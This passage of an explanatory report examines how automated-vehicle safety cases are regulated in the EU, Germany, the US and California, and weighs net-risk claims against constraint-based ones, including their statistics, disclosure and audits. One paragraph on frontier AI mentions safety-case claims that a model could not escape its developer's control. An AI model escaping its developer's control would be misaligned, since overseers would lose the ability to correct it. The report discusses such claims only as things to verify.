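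These limits are not absolute, because a manufacturer may depart from the listed parameters if it documents its own measures and shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. Since "unreasonable" refers to the overall level of risk, this appears to allow a weaker result in one situation if the overall risk is low enough. An authority that wants to prevent this should require evidence about that specific situation.

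#### Review and amendment

A national approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, reviews the case. It assesses the safety argument, audits the safety management system and runs its own tests, but it checks the documents through "targeted spot checks" rather than repeating all the work. If it is satisfied, the remaining risk is legally acceptable for market entry. The manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety throughout its life.

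*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 without changing the suggested death rate. It added requirements for cars that park themselves, as a first step towards ending the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of driverless vehicle. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h while parking themselves and must avoid colliding with anything in or entering their path.

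For parking systems, the approval authority sets the pass-or-fail criteria, so the manufacturer cannot choose an easy threshold. But the manufacturer still specifies the "smallest relevant object", which is the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the tests use an object of that size. If a system could not detect a crawling toddler, its manufacturer could specify something larger, and the car might pass. The authority can ask for additional scenarios, and a good reviewer would add one with a toddler.

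### Germany

Germany was the first country to write approval rules for automated vehicles on its own roads, with laws in 2017 and 2021 and a detailed regulation in 2022. Its permits are separate from EU approval and apply only in Germany. Nolte and colleagues found that the rules contain several incompatible ideas of safety. The table shows how four passages, read literally, apply to two hypothetical shuttles.

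| What the German regulation says | Shuttle exactly as safe as local drivers | Shuttle twice as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Operation must not endanger life and limb | Fails | Fails |
| The authority must revoke the permit if it becomes apparent that hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out" | Fails | Fails |
| Operation must not significantly endanger people beyond the general risk typical of local traffic | Passes | Passes |
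| Test cases must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones | Fails | Passes |

No vehicle could pass all four, because some risk always remains. The authorities will presumably read the strict passages loosely, but a developer can't be sure how loosely until a court has ruled. The writer of a German safety case should therefore state which passage each claim addresses and agree on the interpretation with the authority before gathering evidence.

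The legal requirement on traffic rules has a similar defect. A vehicle must be capable of complying with the rules by itself, which could mean that the operator would lose its permit after a single violation. Human drivers can appeal to a general duty of care and consideration that leaves room for judgement, but Nolte and colleagues are unsure whether developers can rely on this duty when designing software.

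Another passage of the regulation refers to the wrong standard. It requires a vehicle at a junction to keep a time to collision of more than three seconds. A manufacturer that departs from this must carry out a state-of-the-art safety evaluation, for which following ISO 26262 is sufficient. But ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a car that pulls out too close to oncoming traffic because its designers chose too small a gap has not malfunctioned. The evaluation could therefore miss the danger it is supposed to examine.

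#### The ethics commission of 2017

People often cite Germany's ethics commission in support of positive risk balance. In its 2017 report, the commission did say that governments should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. But the same rule puts the protection of individuals above utilitarian calculation, and others restrict what a developer may do to lower the total:

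- When a crash is unavoidable, the software must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition.
- It must not offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- Those who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The commission therefore treated a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. The 2021 law adopted some of these limits. It gives human life priority over other interests and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics when harm is unavoidable. These rules cover the moment of a crash, which is rare. A developer that follows them still has to decide whether its fleet may shift risk from passengers to pedestrians.

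### The United States

American federal law does not require a developer to write a safety case or get approval before release. The manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors but include no test of how well software drives.

#### Recalls

Control over driving behaviour comes mainly through recalls:

1. NHTSA learns of a problem from crash reports, complaints or the news, and may open an investigation.
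2. If the manufacturer concludes that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA. If it disagrees, NHTSA can order a recall, which the manufacturer may challenge in court.
3. The manufacturer fixes the vehicles free of charge. For a robotaxi company, which usually owns its fleet, this often means a software update.

A safety defect is a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, and NHTSA judges that risk defect by defect. If a fleet prevents 800 injuries a year compared with human drivers, but one software fault causes 5, the company can't offset the 5 against the 800 and has to fix the fault. The recalls over rolling stops, school buses and construction zones all worked this way. Recalls therefore enforce something like safety constraints, which are written down only after vehicles have violated them.

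Recalls could miss a fleet that drives worse than human drivers overall but has no specific defect, such as Koopman's hypothetical fleet that drives like an average 18-year-old. NHTSA would need crash rates to detect such a fleet, but companies don't have to report the miles needed to calculate them. NHTSA has asked to extend crash reporting for three more years with lighter requirements.

#### Planned federal tests

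NHTSA plans to write some constraints in advance. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that the agency will seek comments on a list of "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them, and wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. The agency is also removing requirements written for human drivers, and has proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that humans will never drive.

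Fixed tests would solve one problem with the UN and EU approach because the regulator would set a public threshold. They would also cover each behaviour separately, as the constraint view requires. But a track test can't establish a low failure rate. If a vehicle passes all 20 runs of a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. A manufacturer could also tune its software to the published scenarios, and the vehicle could then do worse in slightly different ones. The tests would work better as a minimum, with a safety case covering what they leave out.

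Federal law makes that combination difficult. Sidley notes that safety standards have to be specific and objective, but a safety case depends on judgement. American officials helped to write the UN's global version, but Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it into federal law. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

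#### California

In California, a company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before it can operate autonomous vehicles on public roads. The department must be satisfied that the vehicles are safe to operate there. To charge passengers, the company needs a separate permit from the utilities commission. In April 2025 the department proposed requiring applicants for driverless permits to submit a safety case.

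The department's orders can also take effect much faster than a recall. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the October 2023 crash. In November 2026 the state ordered Waymo off its freeways over trouble in construction zones, despite Waymo's low injury rate on city streets. Restricting where the vehicles drive addresses the broken constraint and leaves most of the service running. If a federal law replaced state rules without giving NHTSA a similar power, regulators would lose their quickest way to respond when a safety case proves wrong.

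### Safety cases outside road vehicles

Regulators in other industries have more experience of setting the threshold themselves. Britain's safety regulator has long treated a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year as the most that a worker should normally face, and 1 in 10,000 as the most for a member of the public exposed to an industrial hazard. Below those limits, operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms still have to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Developers of advanced AI have no comparable figure and no human accident record to use as a baseline. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. In such cases, the threshold is usually a claim about what a model can't do or what its safeguards would stop, such as that it could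 not escape its developer's control during testing. This resembles a constraint more than a limit on total harm, because a model's usefulness elsewhere does not compensate if the claim is false. But OpenAI adopted the practice itself, so unless a regulator intervenes, the company that wants to release the model also decides how much evidence is enough.

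## Whether constraint-based safety claims are easier or harder to check

If a company decides for itself how much evidence is enough, everyone else needs a way to check its safety claims. How easily they can do this depends on whether any evidence could show that a claim is false, whether an outsider could repeat the check, and how soon the evidence arrives.

Koopman and Widen do not compare constraints with net risk on these three points, so the comparison in the table is this report's own analysis. The last column assumes a fleet that drives 4 million miles and meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week.

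| Claim | What would show that it is false | Could an outsider repeat the check? | Time needed to notice a rate twice the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet causes no more deaths than human drivers | Clearly more deaths than human drivers would have caused | Yes, if the company publishes its mileage | About 3 years |
| The cars illegally pass at most 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses | Clearly more than 1 violation per 1,000 encounters | Only if the company publishes how many such buses its cars meet | About 3 weeks |
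| No car ever moves with a person underneath | One case | Yes, anyone who sees or films a case can report it | None, since a single case is enough |
| The fleet causes no "substantive" increase in risk to any group | Nothing, until someone defines "substantive" and the groups | No | Unknown |

As with small groups of road users, detecting that a fleet's rate is twice the limit takes enough driving for a fleet exactly at the limit to have had about nine events. For deaths, that is 9 × 74 million = 666 million miles, by which time the fleet with twice the rate would have killed about 18 people. For school buses, it is 9,000 encounters.

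A full net-risk claim is harder to check than the first row suggests, because it also covers unrecorded harm, such as harm caused by late ambulances.

### What constraints make easier

A single event can refute a claim that a system always meets a constraint. If Cruise had claimed that its cars would never move with a person underneath, the crash of October 2023 would have disproved it. No single crash can refute a claim about net risk, because even a very safe fleet will have some crashes.

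Most constraints allow some violations, though, so one video of a car illegally passing a school bus does not refute a limit of 1 in 1,000. A large fleet will also eventually break almost any constraint that allows none. If its cars illegally pass 1 in 100,000 school buses and meet 3,000 a week, there is a 79% chance of at least one violation within a year. A developer who promised "never" then has to restrict the cars or admit that the promise should have been a maximum rate.

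Outsiders can also see many violations. Austin's school district found Waymo's violations with its own cameras, without data from the company. San Francisco's fire department recorded interference that a count of proven injuries would have missed. Koopman counts driving through a police scene where officers have drawn their weapons, or parking across a firehouse driveway, as a safety problem even if nobody has died.

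Separate claims are also easier to follow up. If a claim about school buses fails, the reviewer knows what to investigate. A small rise in total risk could have many causes, and if total risk falls, the reviewer might miss the failure entirely.

Engineers who start from an overall limit often end up with separate tests. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers who follow ISO 21448 break global acceptance criteria down into measurable targets for each class of scenario. Each target can have its own statistical confidence level. But developers may derive every target from a single limit on total risk, so using separate tests does not necessarily mean they hold the constraint view.

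### What constraints make harder

Under Koopman and Widen's definition, a safety case has to show that the system meets a "comprehensive set of safety constraints". Anyone can challenge whether the set is comprehensive by naming a missing constraint, but no test can establish that none is missing. Koopman and Widen accept that some requirements may be unknown when developers release a vehicle, such as those from future court rulings.

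Progress figures can make a list of safety claims look more complete than it is. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, said its safety case for its Dallas to Houston route was 99% complete at the end of January 2025, according to Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025). The company promised not to launch until the case was complete. But this percentage can count only the claims that someone has written down. If a developer has settled 990 of 1,000 listed claims but overlooked another 50, its case is about 94% complete, and nobody can calculate that figure without knowing how many claims are missing.

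Counting deaths is better than checking specific constraints for detecting hazards that nobody foresaw, because the count includes deaths from unforeseen causes. If cars start killing people in a new way, the total rises even if no constraint covers it. This is a good reason to include a limit on total harm among the constraints.

The wording of a constraint can also make a claim hard to check. Koopman's example constraints allow "justifiable deviations" from road rules and ask whether a vehicle can "reasonably avoid" mishaps. Koopman offers them as a starting point and says there are other ways to set the thresholds, but if a developer copied the wording, two fair-minded people could judge the resulting claim differently. An outsider could repeat the count of violations, but the result would depend on who decided which ones were justified. Suppose a fleet runs 40 red lights in 100,000 encounters,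 and the limit is 10 unjustified violations. One reviewer excuses 35 of them, mostly because the cars were making way for ambulances, and passes the fleet with 5. Another excuses only 20 and fails it with 20.

Nolte and colleagues describe "safety" and "risk" as "empty signifiers", words with so little fixed meaning that people can agree on them while having different things in mind. The same is true of "unjustified". They mention that a regulation can be made concrete by giving manufacturers metrics and checklists or by defining its terms precisely. A constraint on unjustified violations needs both, because a metric can't be applied until someone defines which violations count as unjustified.

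A developer can also choose its stakeholders selectively. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for allowing driverless passenger services in the city, including road danger, congestion, accessibility, passenger safeguarding and interaction with emergency services. A company that consulted only its passengers and the police might never hear about wheelchair access, yet could truthfully say that it met every constraint its stakeholders requested. An opponent such as a rival taxi firm could also choose its constraints selectively, demanding a limit so strict that no vehicle would ever meet it.

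The people who write the safety case may also help decide what passes. UL 4600 leaves the definition of "safe" to them. Koopman and Widen would give stakeholders that role, but someone still has to turn stakeholders' demands into a list of criteria, and that is often the developer. Favarò and colleagues explain that new criteria at Waymo usually start as background information and may later join the formal review through an internal "graduation process". Not letting an untested measure block a release is reasonable, but an outsider can't tell whether a criterion is absent because it isn't ready or because the cars would fail it. A less scrupulous company could try 25 measures and publish only the 20 on which its cars did well.

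*Automated vehicles problems and solutions*, by the British accident-prevention charity RoSPA, says that operators have little guidance on preparing a safety case and that government must define acceptable risk. The government would then make the most important choice instead of the developer, whichever definition of safety it adopted.

### The judgement inside a net-risk figure

One argument for net risk is that people can understand it. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) says that road authorities need unambiguous results that they can explain to politicians and the public, and it recommends basing assessments on risk because it is a widely understood concept. "Half as many injuries as human drivers" is easier to grasp than a table of twenty constraints, but producing that figure requires several contestable choices.

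The baseline can vary widely. The two human injury benchmarks for San Francisco, 1.27 and 6.71 per million miles, differ by a factor of about five. Before collecting data, a developer also has to decide what kind of comparison makes a risk acceptable. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 lists several possible rationales. A developer can derive its limit from accident statistics, the limits for comparable systems, or what further risk reduction is feasible, so two developers could follow the standard correctly and arrive at different limits.

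The weights matter as much. In this invented example, the fleet causes more deaths than human drivers but fewer injuries:

| Per 100 million miles | Deaths | Injuries | Total if a death counts as 100 injuries | Total if a death counts as 300 injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1 | 300 | 400 | 600 |
| Fleet | 2 | 100 | 300 | 700 |

The fleet is safer than human drivers with one weight and more dangerous with the other, and the total harm is equal at a weight of 200. A reader who saw only "25% less harm than human drivers" would not know that the result depended on the weight. When a constraint includes the word "substantive", readers can at least see that somebody has to make a judgement.

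Even Waymo, the company with the most data, does not calculate a total for risk. Favarò and colleagues write that "a fully quantitative aggregate roll-up of risks" from many different sources is not currently achievable. Waymo can, however, calculate rates for particular outcomes, such as injury crashes.

Outsiders have nonetheless been more successful at checking those rates than constraints. Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers at IIHS could compare its crash rate with their own human benchmark and confirm a large reduction. Their study covered only crashes, and Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, calls other behaviour on the road an "unexplored area". Nobody outside the company and its regulators can calculate how often Waymo's cars illegally pass the school buses they meet, because Waymo has not published the number of encounters. If the data were public, the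 constraint would be much quicker to check than the death rate, so the difficulty here comes from unpublished data and not from how safety is defined.

### Passing every test

A developer with twenty constraints needs at least twenty tests. Requiring the system to pass all of them greatly raises the chance of rejecting a good system, without raising the chance of accepting a bad one.

Suppose each test passes a compliant system 95% of the time, and the results are independent. The chance that the system passes all twenty is

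0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If a developer runs twenty independent tests and each wrongly fails a good system 5% of the time, a system that meets every constraint will fail at least one test 64% of the time. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the same effect at Spotify, where staff test a change to the app against several measures before releasing it. If ten independent tests each pass a harmless change 80% of the time, the change passes all ten less than 11% of the time. They address this by designing each test so that it rarely fails a good product, which usually takes more data. To keep the overall chance of wrongly failing a good system below 5%, a developer with twenty tests needs each one to wrongly fail it at most 0.25% of the time.

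The table shows how much the design of the test matters. Its figures are for a hypothetical fleet that violates each of twenty constraints in 1 of 5,000 encounters, when the limit is 1 in 1,000.

| Test for each constraint | Chance that the fleet passes one test | Chance that it passes all twenty | Chance that a fleet just over the limit passes one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violations in 3,000 encounters | 55% | 1 in 160,000 | 5.0% |
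| At most 6 violations in 12,000 encounters | 98.8% | 79% | 4.6% |

Both tests are equally strict on a bad fleet, but a good fleet has almost no chance of passing twenty of the smaller tests. A regulator who requires zero violations in small samples will reject nearly every fleet or have to make exceptions.

#### Why a bad system is no more likely to pass

If a system must pass all twenty tests, and each test has a 5% chance of passing a system that doesn't meet its requirement, a bad system has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. More tests would give it more chances only if it needed to pass just one. The statistician Roger Berger explained why in a 1980 report on checking manufactured goods, *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*. His example is upholstery fabric, which a buyer wants to accept only if it meets all nine standards for properties such as strength,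 colourfastness and flammability.

The argument is short. Suppose a system breaks constraint number 7. To win approval it has to pass every test, including the one for constraint 7, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing that one. Passing all twenty can't be more likely than passing one of them, so

P(passes all twenty) ≤ P(passes test 7) ≤ 0.05.

This is now called the intersection-union test. It does not require the tests to be independent, and a developer does not need to make each test stricter as the list of constraints grows. Berger shows that the risk of wrongly passing a product is highest when it only just fails one standard and easily meets the others. A product with several faults is less likely to pass. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives the example of two independent tests at the 5% level, where a system that breaks both constraints passes with a probability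 of 0.05² = 0.25%.

This is consistent with the shuttle example, in which the doubts about three goals added up to 15%. That figure is the worst-case chance that at least one of the three tests gives a false pass. A false pass leads to a wrong release only if the shuttles also pass the other two tests, so an operator who only wants to limit the chance of releasing shuttles that break a constraint can keep to 3,000 ambulance encounters. An operator who publishes each result as a separate claim and wants 95% confidence that all three are correct needs 4,100.

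#### What the 5% does not cover

The guarantee applies to one attempt, but developers will be tempted to try again after a failure because even a fully compliant system often fails. If a system that breaks a constraint gets ten independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. The developer should have to report every attempt and explain what it changed in between, and the regulator should set a stricter limit for repeat attempts.

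The share of approved systems that are compliant can also be lower than 95%. If 100 compliant systems and 100 that break one constraint take the tests, about 36 of the compliant systems pass, along with as many as 5 of the others, so up to 12% of the approved systems would break a constraint.

*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions relaxing each individual test as another response to the low pass rate. That may suit a psychology experiment, but in a safety case it raises the chance of approving a dangerous system. Collecting more data avoids this but takes longer.

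The calculation also covers only the listed constraints, so a system can pass all twenty tests and still break an unlisted constraint every day.

A pure net-risk case needs only one test, which a compliant system could pass 95% of the time. That makes it cheaper for developers than a constraint-based case.

### Who can see the evidence

These tests don't help the public if the company keeps the results secret. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that scholars and policymakers disagree about how much safety data companies should disclose. Companies currently disclose very different amounts. Waymo publishes crash data and methods but not its targets. Aurora publishes the outline of its safety argument but, as Loba and colleagues point out, no evidence for the claims in it.

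Tesla has disclosed less. Its Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, although a federal standard requires that a foot control activate the brakes. In September 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the car met such standards. According to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), Tesla's public reply was one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." The requirement is clear and anyone can see that the car has no pedal, but the public can't assess Tesla's reasons for thinking that the car complies.

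Regulatory approval does not necessarily make safety evidence public. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which still requires an attentive human driver, and has promoted it across the EU. Kirkham and Mannes (2026), in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret*, report that RDW will not explain why it judged the system safe, because doing so would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. Tesla had been pressing RDW to keep the documents confidential since late 2024. RDW says it tested the system extensively itself on tracks and public roads and did not rely on Tesla's statistics, which Reuters had found to be inflated. But it does not say how it measured safety, so outsiders cannot tell whether it applied a limit on total risk, a list of constraints or neither.

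#### What independent assessors examine

An independent assessor can examine confidential evidence on the public's behalf. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. For the safety case programme, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policies, from writing claims to managing the whole process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. For remote assistance, they examined training and spent several days watching operations. Waymo says that both programmes met industry best practice, and that the safety case programme also satisfied the international standard ISO 15026-2.

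About two months later, a remote employee gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Waymo (2024) reported that TÜV SÜD had also reviewed its programme for training and working with emergency crews. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance. Neither incident shows that the auditors made a mistake, because a well-run programme can still have failures. But these audits did not establish how often remote staff give wrong answers or how often cars block ambulances. To check a constraint on either, an assessor would also need to count the failures and the encounters.

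*Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) calls for a single federal reporting framework for automated vehicles, arguing that without good data, headlines and anecdotes dominate the debate. This is right about rates, since a video of one car passing a school bus doesn't show how many others stopped. But a single well-documented incident can show that a strict constraint has been violated.

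Companies have a reasonable interest in protecting their software, but they can support a constraint claim without disclosing much. To check the school bus limit, an outsider needs the threshold, the numbers of encounters and violations, and the software version, none of which would show a competitor how the car recognises a bus.

### What makes a constraint claim checkable

A constraint claim can be easier to check than a claim about total harm, but only under certain conditions:

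- The developer publishes the threshold before it sees the results, including how many violations the test allows and what happens after a failure.
- It defines the exposure, such as every encounter with a school bus that has its red lights flashing, whether or not the software recognised the bus.
- It opens the data, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation for each city and release. An independent assessor should compare a sample with the raw recordings and with outside sources, such as school bus cameras. Where a constraint depends on judgement, the developer should also publish each decision to excuse a violation, with the reason.
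- It states a rule for adding constraints, and someone other than the developer applies it.

The last condition concerns the word "comprehensive". A city could, for example, let anyone propose a constraint by naming a harm, the people at risk and a way to measure it. An independent panel would have 60 days to accept or reject the proposal and publish its reasons. An accepted constraint would apply from the next software release, or immediately if someone could be killed before then. Requiring a specific harm and measure would make it harder for a rival taxi firm to block the service with an impossible demand. The developer would also find it harder to ignore an inconvenient constraint, because the panel would make the decision.

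Nobody could use this rule to prove that the list was complete, but the developer could make a narrower claim instead, that it meets every constraint the panel has accepted and that no proposal has waited longer than 60 days. If this claim were false, anyone with access to the panel's records and the test data could show it.
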